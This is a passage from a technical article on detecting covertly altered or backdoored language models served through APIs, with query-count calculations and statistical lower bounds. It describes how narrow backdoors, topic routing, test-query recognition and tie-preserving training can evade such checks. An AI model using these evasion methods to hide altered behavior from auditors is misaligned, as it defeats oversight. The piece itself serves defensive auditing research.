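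The method also works on live services, where it found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. As the temperature approaches zero, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly zero the number departs from that limit on many providers' endpoints. Chauvin describes this as a mystery in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*.

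Border inputs work better for monitoring one service over time than for comparing a suspect copy with a trusted copy hosted elsewhere. When two providers offered the same model, a border input on one had only 2.4 times an ordinary prompt's odds of being a border input on the other. At that ratio, if 2% of ordinary prompts were border inputs on the second service, only about 5% of the first service's border inputs would also be border inputs on the second. Some of these providers may have quantized the model differently, but different hardware can also break a tie.

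In their main experiments, the four tests used these numbers of queries:

| Test | Queries to the suspect model | Maximum answer length | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel test | 250 | 50 tokens | Answers from the trusted model |
| Rank test | 100 | 30 tokens | Trusted model running locally |
| Log-probability tracking | 10 | 1 token | Log-probabilities from both models |
| Border-input tracking | 15 | 1 token | Border inputs found beforehand |

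### How much the choice of prompt matters

Chauvin and colleagues compared 16 prompts for log-probability tracking and found that the choice of prompt hardly mattered. The AUC differed by about one percentage point between the shortest and longest prompts.

*Trust from afar* came to the opposite conclusion, that detection depended mainly on the choice of prompts and much less on the kind of modification. It measured how many queries it takes to detect fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions of GPT-2, a small model OpenAI released in 2019. No ordinary set of prompts detected a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a trigger, but a single query was enough when the prompts were designed with the trigger in mind.

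The two findings are compatible because the models were altered differently. The TinyChange variants were made by general fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise, all of which affect the model's response to almost every prompt. The GPT-2 backdoor evidently changed responses to ordinary prompts too little for those prompts to reveal it. It is closer to the narrow alterations a defender would be looking for, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a single backdoor can't show how often backdoors in larger models affect responses to ordinary prompts.

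### False alarms from harmless changes

The sensitivity that lets these tests work with few queries also makes them react to harmless changes. *AgentProv* (2026) kept the weights and settings of five models fixed and added a system message containing a single space. The kernel test then reported a different model in three of the five cases. Such differences are common in practice. In a scan of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% departed from the model's official chat template, the fixed text wrapped around each message, and some of these inserted hidden system prompts.

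A missing space in the output can be just as misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that the kernel test flagged one provider's copy of Mistral every time. The provider was dropping the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once they restored the space, the test flagged the copy only 21% of the time. The rank test, which doesn't compare positions, had flagged it 19% of the time even before the fix.

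Conversation history can have the same effect. According to *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), Google's Gemma at first picked 3 as its "random digit" 94% of the time, but later it picked 7 in 77% of cases. When the reference answers came from fresh conversations, the kernel test rejected honest copies of every model in 55% to 100% of repetitions. A defender with access to the official model can avoid this by collecting reference answers after similar conversations.

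An overall tolerance doesn't solve the problem here either. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by their one-word answers to requests such as naming a random color. Switching to another provider of the same model changed this fingerprint by a median of 0.227, about half the 0.463 that separated different models. A threshold high enough to ignore a change of provider could easily miss a narrow alteration that only slightly affects these answers.

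An alarm from any of these tests, as with log-probability tracking, is therefore only a reason to look more closely.

### Alterations that leak little or nothing

A test that raises no alarm is harder to interpret, because an adversary can try to reduce leakage, for example by penalizing changes on other topics during training. None of the TinyChange variants was trained this way, so the benchmark scores don't show how well the tests would work against such an adversary.

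Lamerton and Roger measured a typical drift of 0.003 nats, averaged over many tokens. If an alteration shifts the first token by that much, a token with a probability of 50% might rise to about 54%. Detecting that from sampled tokens would take roughly 1,000 answers. The token's log-probability would rise by about 0.07, which a few requests could reveal if server noise is smaller than that. But the shift at any particular token could be much smaller than the average.

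Border inputs make leakage harder to hide because even a tiny shift can break a tie. An adversary who knew the prompts could train the model to preserve those ties, but the defender can keep the prompts secret and has many to choose from. Shifts smaller than the rounding and noise that created the ties would still go undetected.

An alteration may also leak nothing at all. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) points out that random spot checks cannot find wrong behavior on inputs that are rare in the test data, even if the model performs well overall. A provider can get the same result without touching the weights, by sending every prompt about one topic to a different model. The analysis by Zhu and colleagues allows for this kind of routing. Off the topic, users would get the trusted model itself, and no amount of sensitivity would help. (A provider that recognizes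 test queries and routes them in the same way poses a separate problem.)

In the running example, routing would leave the defender with only the on-topic difference to detect. With 100 prompts drawn at random from the thousand topics, the rank test would have about a 10% chance of including the altered topic. Even if it did, only one of the 100 answers would come from the altered model. The kernel test, with 25 prompts, would have a 2.5% chance of including the topic. Log-probability tracking would miss it because its prompt is the letter "x".

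## Calculating the number of queries when the topic is unknown

If an alteration doesn't leak, the defender can detect it only from answers on the altered topic. The simplest approach is to draw prompts at random from a broad pool and have a judge flag the answers. The number of queries this takes depends mainly on whether the trusted model ever gives a flagged answer.

### If the trusted model never shows the behavior

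If the base rate is zero, one flagged answer from the suspect model is enough to show that the two models differ, with a false alarm rate of zero. The defender doesn't need to query the trusted model.

A random query lands on the topic with probability ε, and the suspect model then shows the behavior with probability δ. Each query therefore exposes the alteration with probability εδ, and m queries all fail to expose it with probability

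(1 − εδ)^m ≈ e^(−mεδ)

Setting this equal to the miss probability that the defender will accept, and solving for m, gives

m = ln(1/miss probability) / (εδ)

If the running example had a base rate of zero and the same on-topic effect, εδ would be 0.0002, or one query in 5,000. A power of 80% means a miss probability of 0.2. Dividing ln(1/0.2), which is about 1.61, by 0.0002 shows that the defender would need about 8,000 queries. For a power of 95%, the total would be about 15,000.

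Srivastava derives the same formula without δ for the number of random queries needed to hit the topic at least once. With a topic share of 0.001, it gives 2,996 queries for a 95% chance. That is enough if every on-topic answer reveals the alteration. In the example, the suspect model behaves normally in four out of five on-topic answers, so the defender needs five times as many queries.

### If the trusted model sometimes shows it

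When the trusted model also gives flagged answers, a single one from the suspect model proves nothing. The defender can instead run a pooled test, which compares the two models' overall flagged rates after n queries to each. The required n follows from comparing the expected difference with its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in that difference:

1. The expected difference between the two rates is εδ, the on-topic effect diluted by the topic share.
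2. A single yes-or-no judgment has variance p0(1 − p0). The difference between two independent averages of n judgments has variance 2p0(1 − p0)/n, and the standard error is the square root of this.
3. The test reports a difference if the observed gap exceeds z_α standard errors. For a false alarm rate of 5%, z_α is 1.645.
4. To exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the expected gap must lie another 0.842 standard errors above it. This second number is z_power.

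The expected difference must therefore equal z_α + z_power standard errors, which gives

n = (z_α + z_power)² × 2p0(1 − p0) / (εδ)²

In the running example, (1.645 + 0.842)² is about 6.18, 2p0(1 − p0) is 0.095 and (εδ)² is 0.00000004, so the pooled test needs about 14.7 million queries to each model. The trusted model would give about 734,000 flagged answers and the suspect model about 2,900 more, while the difference typically varies by about 1,200 by chance. With only a million queries to each model, the test would have about 16% power.

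The topic share is squared because off-topic queries add noise but no signal. Halving the topic share therefore quadruples the number of queries needed. When the base rate is zero, off-topic queries add no noise, so halving the topic share only doubles the number of queries.

The error rates affect the number of queries much less than the topic share does. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, trace the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power to a judgment that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a miss, which was never meant as a universal rule. A defender looking for sabotage may well consider a miss worse, but raising the power to 95% increases the total only from 15 million to about 26 million. A one-sided test fits a behavior-specific null, since only an increase counts. The paper's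 default, a two-sided test, looks for a difference in either direction and would take 27% more queries.

### What knowing the topic is worth

A defender who knows the topic can ask only about that topic, where the rates are 5% and 25%. These rates are too far apart to share one variance, so the standard formula given by Naqvi and colleagues uses both:

n = (z_α + z_power)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

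With p1 = 0.05 and p2 = 0.25, this gives 6.18 × 0.235 / 0.04, or about 36 queries to each model. The formula's normal approximation is rough when the trusted model is expected to give only two flagged answers. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives about 38, and a standard correction for small counts raises that to about 48.

Knowing the trusted model's rate in advance also helps. If the defender knows it is 5%, they need to ask the suspect model only 16 on-topic questions. Raising an alarm at three or more flagged answers then gives a false alarm rate of 4.3% and a power of 80%. Knowing the exact rate helps much less when the topic is unknown. It removes the trusted model's share of the noise, which reduces the queries to the suspect model from about 15 million to about 7 million.

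Sometimes a defender knows the topic but can't choose the prompts, for example when working from a random sample of logged conversations. Only one conversation in a thousand is on the topic, so collecting 36 on-topic conversations takes about 36,000 per model. That is enough because the defender can discard the rest. The pooled test's 15 million queries include nearly 15,000 on-topic ones, about 400 times as many as the defender would need if he or she could identify them.

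Companies that test changes to their websites have the same problem. *Diluted Treatment Effect Estimation for Trigger Analysis in Online Controlled Experiments* (Deng and Hu, 2015) describes search features at Microsoft that affect less than 0.1% of traffic, so their effect nearly disappears in the overall average. Microsoft therefore analyzes only the affected traffic, and requires this for any feature that reaches less than 20% of traffic. It can do so because it can log when the feature would have appeared, even for users who don't have it, but a defender who doesn't know the topic has no such log.

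The following table shows how the required number of queries changes with the topic share when prompts are random, the on-topic effect is 0.20 and the power is 80%. With a base rate of zero, only the suspect model needs to be queried. The other columns show the number of queries per model.

| Topic share | Base rate 0%, topic unknown | Base rate 5%, topic known | Base rate 5%, topic unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
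| 10% | 80 | 360 | 1,500 |
| 1% | 800 | 3,600 | 150,000 |
| 0.1% | 8,000 | 36,000 | 15 million |

### Judge errors as a base rate

Even if the trusted model never shows the behavior, its base rate is above zero when the judge wrongly flags some answers. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If the true rate is θ, and the labeler catches a fraction r of violations and wrongly flags a fraction f of everything else, the measured rate is

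rθ + f(1 − θ)

When violations are rare, false positives can make up much of what a labeler flags. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeler wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

Suppose the trusted model in the running example never shows the behavior, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of answers. Over 8,000 random queries to the suspect model, the judge will flag about 80 answers wrongly and, on average, 1.6 correctly. A defender who raised an alarm at the first flagged answer would raise a false alarm for practically every unaltered model. Keeping the false alarm rate at 5% over 8,000 queries would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one answer in 160,000.

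The defender therefore has to use the pooled test with a base rate of 1%. This test requires about 3.1 million queries to each model, nearly 400 times as many as the defender needed when querying only the suspect model with a perfect judge.

Veterinarians face the same difficulty when they certify a herd as free of disease. If the test can give false positives, one positive result does not prove that the herd is infected. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that sets a cut-point, the largest number of positive results a herd can have and still pass.

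An error rate of 1% is realistic for a good judge on a well-defined task. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a check against human labels found three false positives in 200 for one judge and one in 200 for another. But many judges do much worse. *AICompanionBench* (2026) tested 20 judge configurations on conversations with companion chatbots, and the judges wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the harmless conversations. The rate was 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4. Even if a judge with one of these rates missed nothing, the pooled test would need about 31 million queries per model at 9% and about 109 million at 26%.

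The base rate also depends on the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge with 12 versions of its prompt, and the measured rate of harmful answers from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Changing only the prompt's wording, not its structure, moved the measured rate by up to 20 percentage points. A defender who changed the judge's prompt between the two models could easily mistake the resulting difference for an alteration.

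Stricter instructions can reduce the number of queries needed even if the judge then misses some real cases. A judge that wrongly flags only 0.1% of answers but catches 70% of real cases would reduce the total from 3.1 million to about 630,000 per model. Dobi and colleagues likewise tune their labeler to minimize false positives while requiring it to catch a minimum share of violations.

The defender can also have a person read the flagged answers. In the example with a 1% error rate, 8,000 queries produce only about 82 of them. If the reader reliably dismisses the false positives, a single confirmed case is again enough, and the defender avoids millions of queries. False positives may be hard to dismiss, though, since Dobi and colleagues report that their labeler's are usually borderline cases. Having a person read the answers also doesn't help if the trusted model itself shows the behavior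 5% of the time, because those flagged answers are genuine.

Statistical corrections for judge error don't reduce the number of queries needed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recovers the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by r − f. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judged rate. Both corrections remove bias, but dividing by r − f enlarges the noise and the difference by the same factor. The defender must also estimate r and f from human labels, which adds uncertainty.

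These corrections work for a comparison only if the judge errs at the same rates on both models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that equal error rates shrink the measured difference by the factor r − f but keep its direction, while unequal rates can distort or reverse the difference. Suppose a harmless update makes answers slightly longer, and the judge wrongly flags 1.02% of them instead of 1.00%, an increase as large as the overall difference in the running example. With 3.1 million queries to each model, the pooled test would raise a false alarm about 80% of the time.

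### Sending the same prompts to both models

Some prompts are more likely than others to produce flagged answers. If each model gets its own random prompts, one may happen to get more of these prompts. Sending both models the same prompts and comparing their answers prompt by prompt removes this source of noise.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts in such a paired test. For a one-sided test, and with the symbols used here, it is

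n = (z_α + z_power)² × (ω² + σ_T²/K + σ_S²/K) / (εδ)²

K is the number of answers the defender draws from each model for each prompt. σ_T² and σ_S² are the average variances of one answer from the trusted and suspect models for a fixed prompt. ω² measures how much the gap between the models' true flagged rates varies from prompt to prompt. Without pairing, the sum of the two models' separate variances across prompts would replace ω².

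For a narrow alteration, ω² is tiny, because the gap is zero on every off-topic prompt. In the running example it is about 0.00004, compared with 0.095 for the total variance without pairing. How much pairing saves therefore depends on how the 5% base rate is spread over prompts:

- If every prompt has a 5% chance of producing a flagged answer, all the noise comes from sampling. Pairing saves nothing, and the total stays at about 15 million queries per model.
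- If one prompt in ten produces a flagged answer half the time and the others never do, pairing reduces the total to about 7.7 million.
- If one prompt in 20 always produces a flagged answer and the others never do, the models' judgments match on every off-topic prompt. A single mismatch then reveals the alteration, so about 8,000 prompts are enough, as with a base rate of zero.

Real models seem to fall between these extremes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to a small Llama model under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The model's decision, such as whether to refuse, stayed the same every time on 68% of the prompts and changed at least once on the rest. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. The variance of a paired difference was usually close to p(1 − p), where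 p is a model's accuracy, which is half the variance of an unpaired comparison. If this also holds for flagged behavior, pairing would cut the 15 million queries to about 7 million.

### Drawing several answers per prompt

Drawing more answers per prompt reduces the sampling noise in Miller's formula, but it doesn't reduce ω². In one of his examples, with 198 questions and moderately correlated scores, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, without pairing or averaging, two typical models have to differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable. Either technique alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

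In both examples, the number of questions is fixed. But a defender who can write or collect new prompts gains nothing by repeating old ones, because the total number of queries is lowest with one answer per prompt. In the running example, drawing ten answers per prompt reduces the number of prompts from 14.7 million to about 1.5 million, but the defender still has to query each model about 14.7 million times. Repeating prompts also raises the chance of missing the topic entirely. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing nothing on the altered topic, however many answers the defender draws per prompt.

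Using log-probabilities instead of sampled answers can eliminate sampling noise if a single token determines whether the judge would flag the answer. Miller recommends this where possible, but advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behavior being measured. For example, a suspect model that says "Yes" 25% of the time and "No" otherwise would always say "No" at temperature zero, so the test would miss the alteration.

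### The power of existing safety benchmarks

Published safety tests are often too small to compare models, even when the difference is spread over all the test prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how many prompts it takes to detect that a model's rate of harmful answers has fallen from 1% to 0.5%. At a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, a one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model, and a two-sided test needs 4,670. The formula for two known rates gives the same figures.

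Kaur then simulated this comparison for eight test suites, and none of them reached 80% power. The results for four of them were:

| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

The harm rates are assumptions, and the suites measure different things. XSTest, for instance, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests. The figures therefore describe what a test of each size could detect, and they don't rank the suites by quality. When Kaur assumed a harm rate of 8% instead of 1%, half of the suites had enough power to detect a halving. (Showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit is a separate task and can take fewer prompts.)

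These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but test authors often write many prompts from one template. If prompts come in groups of m and answers within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 3.4, so 2,100 prompts carry about as much information as 620 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this effect roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions per passage. Pairing largely avoids the problem when the alteration is narrow. Off the topic, the two models respond to a shared template in the same way, so its effect cancels when the defender subtracts one model's result from the other's.

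A fall from 1% to 0.5% is still a far larger overall difference than in the running example, where the suspect model's rate rises by only 0.02 percentage points. With 2,100 random prompts, the size of the largest suite, a pooled test would detect that 0.02-point rise 5.3% of the time and would falsely flag an unaltered model 5% of the time.

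## What no test can do better than

In the running example, the pooled test needs about 15 million queries to each model. A better test might need far fewer, but a lower bound gives a number of queries below which every test must fail. The bounds in this section assume that the defender knows exactly how the trusted model behaves and only has to query the suspect model. This makes the task easier, so the bounds also apply to a defender who has to query both models.

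### Le Cam's two-point argument

Most of these bounds start from an argument by the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Call the complete record of prompts and answers the transcript. A test raises an alarm on some set A of transcripts. Let P₀(A) be the probability of that set if the suspect model is unaltered, and P₁(A) its probability if somebody altered it. The false alarm rate is P₀(A) and the miss probability is 1 − P₁(A), so

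false alarm rate + miss probability = 1 − [ P₁(A) − P₀(A) ]

The bracket is the difference between the probabilities of one event, so it cannot exceed the total variation distance. Hence, for every test,

false alarm rate + miss probability ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

The best test reaches this limit by raising an alarm on all transcripts that are more likely under the altered model, and only on those. A test that always raises an alarm has a total error of 1, and so does one that flips a coin, so a test with a total error close to 1 is useless.

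To find the distance between transcripts, imagine two defenders who send the same m random prompts, one to an unaltered model and the other to an altered one. Suppose the two models also make the same random choices, so that their answers match whenever a prompt is off the topic. This changes nothing for either defender, since each sees only one model. The two transcripts can differ only if at least one prompt hits the topic, so they are identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^m. Any test gives the same verdict on identical transcripts, and that verdict is wrong for one of the two defenders. Therefore

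false alarm rate + miss probability ≥ (1 − ε)^m

With a topic share of 0.001, the total error is at least 0.90 after 100 random queries, 0.37 after 1,000 and 0.05 after 3,000. These limits hold even if a single on-topic answer would reveal the alteration.

In the running example, on-topic answers reveal less than that. The judge flags 5% of them for one model and 25% for the other, so with shared random choices the two judgments still match 80% of the time. Only a fraction εδ of the queries produces a difference, and the bound rises to (1 − εδ)^m. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss probability of 20%, which add up to 0.25, needs at least 6,900 random queries.

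If the base rate is zero, this bound is exact, because raising an alarm at the first flagged answer achieves this total error. With a base rate of 5%, the bound is still 6,900, but the pooled test needs about 7 million queries to the suspect model even when the defender knows the trusted model's rate. Most of this gap comes from the bound's assumption that one differing judgment proves an alteration, which is false when the trusted model also gives flagged answers.

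### Hellinger distance and the 1/H² rule

Total variation distance is awkward here because the distance for one query doesn't determine the distance for many. Statisticians therefore use the squared Hellinger distance:

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σ_y ( √P(y) − √Q(y) )² = 1 − Σ_y √( P(y)Q(y) )

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For independent queries, the sum on the right multiplies, so after n queries

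1 − H²(transcripts) = (1 − H²)^n

*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives the inequalities that connect this to Le Cam's argument. With H² scaled as above, they are

H² ≤ TV ≤ √(2H²)

If the defender sends 0.1/H² queries, the squared Hellinger distance between the transcripts is at most 0.1. The total variation distance is then at most √0.2, or about 0.45, so every test has a total error of at least 0.55. With 3/H² queries, the squared distance is at least 0.95, so the best test has a total error of at most 0.05. The number of queries needed is therefore of order 1/H².

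This one rule covers both formulas for random queries. If the base rate is zero, the flagged rate rises from 0 to εδ, and

H² ≈ εδ / 2

If the base rate is p0, the flagged rate rises from p0 to p0 + εδ, and

H² ≈ (εδ)² / ( 8 p0(1 − p0) )

Taking 1/H² gives 2/(εδ) when the starting probability is zero and 8p0(1 − p0)/(εδ)² when it is p0, the same dependence on the topic share as before. The difference comes from the square roots. Raising a probability from 0 to 0.0002 raises its square root by 0.014, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.0502 raises the square root by only 0.00045. Once squared, the first change is about a thousand times as large as the second.

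The rule also shows how many more queries a defender needs if they ignore which topic each answer came from. If the transcript records topics, H² over all queries is ε times H² on the topic, as with the other two distances. The following table compares 1/H² with the number of random queries to the suspect model needed for 80% power when the defender knows the trusted model's rate.

| Situation | 1/H² | Queries needed |
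|---|---|---|
| Base rate 0%, topic unknown | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Base rate 5%, topic known | 23,000 | 16,000 |
| Base rate 5%, all answers pooled | 9.5 million | 7.3 million |

The rule is only accurate up to a constant factor, and it is less reliable when one kind of error matters much more than the other. If both error probabilities must stay below the same small value, the number of queries is of order ln(1/error)/H². Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, show that this formula can overestimate the number of queries needed when only one error has to be very small. Their example compares a coin that never lands heads with one that occasionally does, which is the same problem as a base rate of zero. In that case, cutting the miss probability from 10% to 0.1% triples the number of queries, from about 11,500 to 34,500 in the running example,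 but a stricter limit on false alarms requires no more queries because the false alarm rate is already zero.

### Random queries and chosen queries

Srivastava applies Le Cam's argument to safety evaluations. In that paper, ε has the same meaning as here, but δ is the share of inputs in deployment that trigger the hidden behavior. To avoid confusion, call that share s. The paper also uses L for the difference in average harm between triggered and normal answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound for an evaluator who sends m random queries is

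expected error in the estimated harm ≥ (sL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The proof has four steps:

1. The altered and unaltered models agree on every input outside the trigger set, so one random query separates them by a total variation distance of at most ε.
2. By the argument with two defenders, m queries leave a total error of at least (1 − ε)^m.
3. The true harm of the two models in deployment differs by at least sL.
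4. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is off by at least half that difference. If both models are equally likely in advance, this happens with probability at least ½(1 − ε)^m, and multiplying the two halves gives the factor of one quarter.

Srivastava also extends the bound to weaker changes, where not every triggered answer looks different and the total variation distance on triggered inputs is c. The result is stated for a distance of at least c, but its proof needs a distance of at most c. With this correction, (1 − ε)^m becomes (1 − cε)^m. In the running example, c is 0.20 for judged answers, which gives the same bound as above.

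An evaluator who can choose each query after reading the earlier answers might seem to have a large advantage. Srivastava removes it by scattering the trigger set at random. A random function assigns every possible prompt a number between 0 and 1, and the prompts with numbers below ε are triggers. The numbers for any m different prompts are independent, so earlier answers reveal nothing about whether the next prompt is a trigger. Each query hits the trigger set with probability ε, and the chance that any of m queries does so is at most mε. If none does, both models produce the same transcript. The worst case for any evaluator is at least as bad as the average over these random trigger sets, which gives

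expected error in the estimated harm ≥ (εL/4) × (1 − mε)

The bound contains ε instead of s because a randomly scattered set also covers, on average, a share ε of the inputs in deployment.

Against a scattered trigger set, a defender who chooses prompts cleverly does no better than one who picks them at random. Each new prompt has a probability of exactly ε of being a trigger, whatever came before, so the chance that m different prompts all miss is exactly (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.001, that chance is still 37% after 1,000 queries. The bound above falls to zero at that point, so it overstates the benefit of choosing queries.

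### Whether 2,996 queries are necessary

According to Srivastava's theorem, a 95% chance of detection at a topic share of 0.001 requires at least ln(1/0.05)/0.001 queries, the 2,996 given earlier. Its proof uses the inequality

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−mε)

and chooses m so that the right side is at most 0.05. This shows that 2,996 queries are enough, but it doesn't rule out that fewer would do.

Necessity follows from solving (1 − ε)^m ≤ 0.05 directly:

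m ≥ ln(1/0.05) / ( −ln(1 − ε) )

For ε = 0.001, the right side is 2,994.2, so the smallest possible number of queries is 2,995, one fewer than the published figure. The gap grows with the topic share. For a share of one half, the theorem's formula gives six queries when five are enough.

It takes 2,995 random queries to hit the topic at least once with 95% probability. By Le Cam's argument, a test that never raises a false alarm cannot reach 95% power with fewer random queries. A test that tolerates some false alarms can reach that power with slightly fewer, for instance by sometimes raising an alarm at random.

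### What leakage and structure change

These bounds assume that the two models behave identically on every input outside the trigger set. This is exactly true if a provider routes only the prompts about one topic to a different model. Training a model to behave differently on the trigger set usually changes its behavior on other inputs too, which is why the border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* can reveal the change even though they are unrelated to the trigger.

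Leakage enters the Hellinger distance as a separate term:

H² over all queries = ε × H² on the topic + (1 − ε) × H² off the topic

In the running example, the on-topic term is about 0.00004. For small differences, H² is roughly a quarter of the KL divergence. At the drift that Lamerton and Roger measured, a 50-token answer off the topic has an H² of about 0.024 to 0.054, at least 500 times the on-topic term. This makes 1/H² about 19 to 42, close to the 15 to 35 answers calculated earlier from the KL divergence. Srivastava notes that the bounds concern worst-case models and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

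The bound for chosen queries also assumes that the trigger set has no structure. If the triggers are scattered at random, a question might trigger the behavior while the same question without its question mark does not. An attacker could build such a model, but it would do little to promote a politician, since most conversations about that politician would be unaffected. The attacker needs the behavior to appear across the whole topic, and a defender can include that topic in a list of topics to test.

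Suppose every on-topic answer reveals the alteration and the defender has a list of 1,000 topics that includes the right one. Asking one question about each topic is certain to find the alteration within 1,000 queries, and covering 950 topics chosen at random gives a 95% chance. Prompts on randomly chosen topics need 2,995 queries for the same chance because many repeat a topic the defender has already tried. A hidden behavior that also appears in response to related prompts is even easier to find.

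*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the benefit of structure. The defender has the complete model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The attacker may change the model's yes-or-no answers on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The trigger is drawn at random after the attacker has chosen the original model, so the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger.

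Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power almost always succeeds if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no.

The defender predicts the proper answer to the suspicious input from the model's answers to other random inputs. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote makes the prediction more reliable. If the class is inflexible, the other answers largely determine the proper one, so an exception is easier to detect. A narrower alteration helps this defender because it corrupts fewer of the random samples, though it is harder to find in a search for an unknown topic.

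This guarantee is of little use for large language models. Networks with billions of parameters form an extremely flexible class, and a topic share of 0.001 is far too large. The method also checks inputs as they arrive, so it can't certify a model in advance.

### Tests that assume nothing about the answers

A defender could try to avoid judges and lists of behaviors by testing whether two models give the same distribution of complete answers to a prompt. Theorists have worked out how many samples such a test needs to detect any sufficiently large difference between distributions over n possible outcomes.

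The easiest case is when the trusted distribution is known and gives each of n outcomes the same probability. Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, proves that on the order of √n/d² samples are necessary and sufficient, where d is the distance to be detected. The proof of the lower bound extends Le Cam's argument from one altered distribution to a random mixture of them. Paninski divides the outcomes into pairs and flips a coin for each pair to decide which outcome becomes slightly more likely and which slightly less. Every distribution built this way is far from uniform, but the increases and decreases cancel on average over the coin flips. A tester who doesn't know the flips therefore learns nothing from a single sample and needs repeated samples from the same pair.

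With N samples and ℓ for twice the total variation distance, the calculation gives

total error ≥ 1 − ½ √( e^(N²ℓ⁴/n) − 1 )

To see roughly what this means for text, suppose a model writes 50 tokens and chooses each one from two equally likely options. That gives 2^50, or about 10^15, possible answers, far fewer than a real model has. Suppose also that the suspect model's distribution is a total variation distance of 0.20 from this one. After 100 million answers to this one prompt, every test still has a total error of at least 0.75 in the worst case.

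Real comparisons are harder because the defender doesn't know the trusted model's distribution over complete answers. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, show that testing two unknown distributions for equality takes a number of samples of order

max( n^(2/3)/d^(4/3), n^(1/2)/d² )

and that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their test counts how often each possible answer i comes from the trusted model (X_i) and from the suspect model (Y_i), and calculates

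Z = Σ_i ( (X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i ) / (X_i + Y_i)

leaving out answers that never appear. An answer that appears only once contributes zero. One that appears twice from the same model contributes +1, and one that appears once from each model contributes −1. If the models are identical, these contributions cancel on average. With 10^15 possible answers, it takes tens of billions of samples before there are enough repeats to detect the difference, ignoring constant factors.

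The number of queries needed depends mostly on the number of possible answers and very little on the error rates. According to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), cutting the failure probability from 10% to 0.1% increases the main term by only about 44%. Allowing for small harmless differences requires more queries.

The numbers are this large because the test has to work against every possible way of rearranging probabilities among the answers, including Paninski's random increases and decreases, which no realistic alteration resembles. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* points out that such general results ignore the structure of language models and the defender's freedom to design prompts. Practical tests detect changes with a few hundred answers or fewer because they look only for particular kinds of difference, such as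 a change in how often each token appears, so they can miss other kinds completely.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a similar conclusion for a defender without a trusted model. In their setting, an attacker may have replaced part of the training data, and the detector is given the trained model and some clean data. They require one detector to work for every possible clean distribution and every attack that differs from it by a set amount. If the data can take infinitely many values, then for any detector there is some attack against which it does no better than guessing, even if it is also given the whole training set and the exact clean distribution.

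For data with finitely many possible values, detection can succeed only if the training set is large enough compared with the number of those values. Even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels, the bound from Pichler and colleagues can require hundreds of trillions of training examples. Their theorem rules out a detector that works without any assumptions about the attacker, but they note that detection can still work in specific scenarios and cite methods that succeed.

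### Limits that depend on cryptography

The bounds so far apply even to a defender with unlimited computing power. Cryptography gives limits of another kind, under which the evidence exists but no efficient method can find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves two such results for classifiers, which are models that assign inputs to categories:

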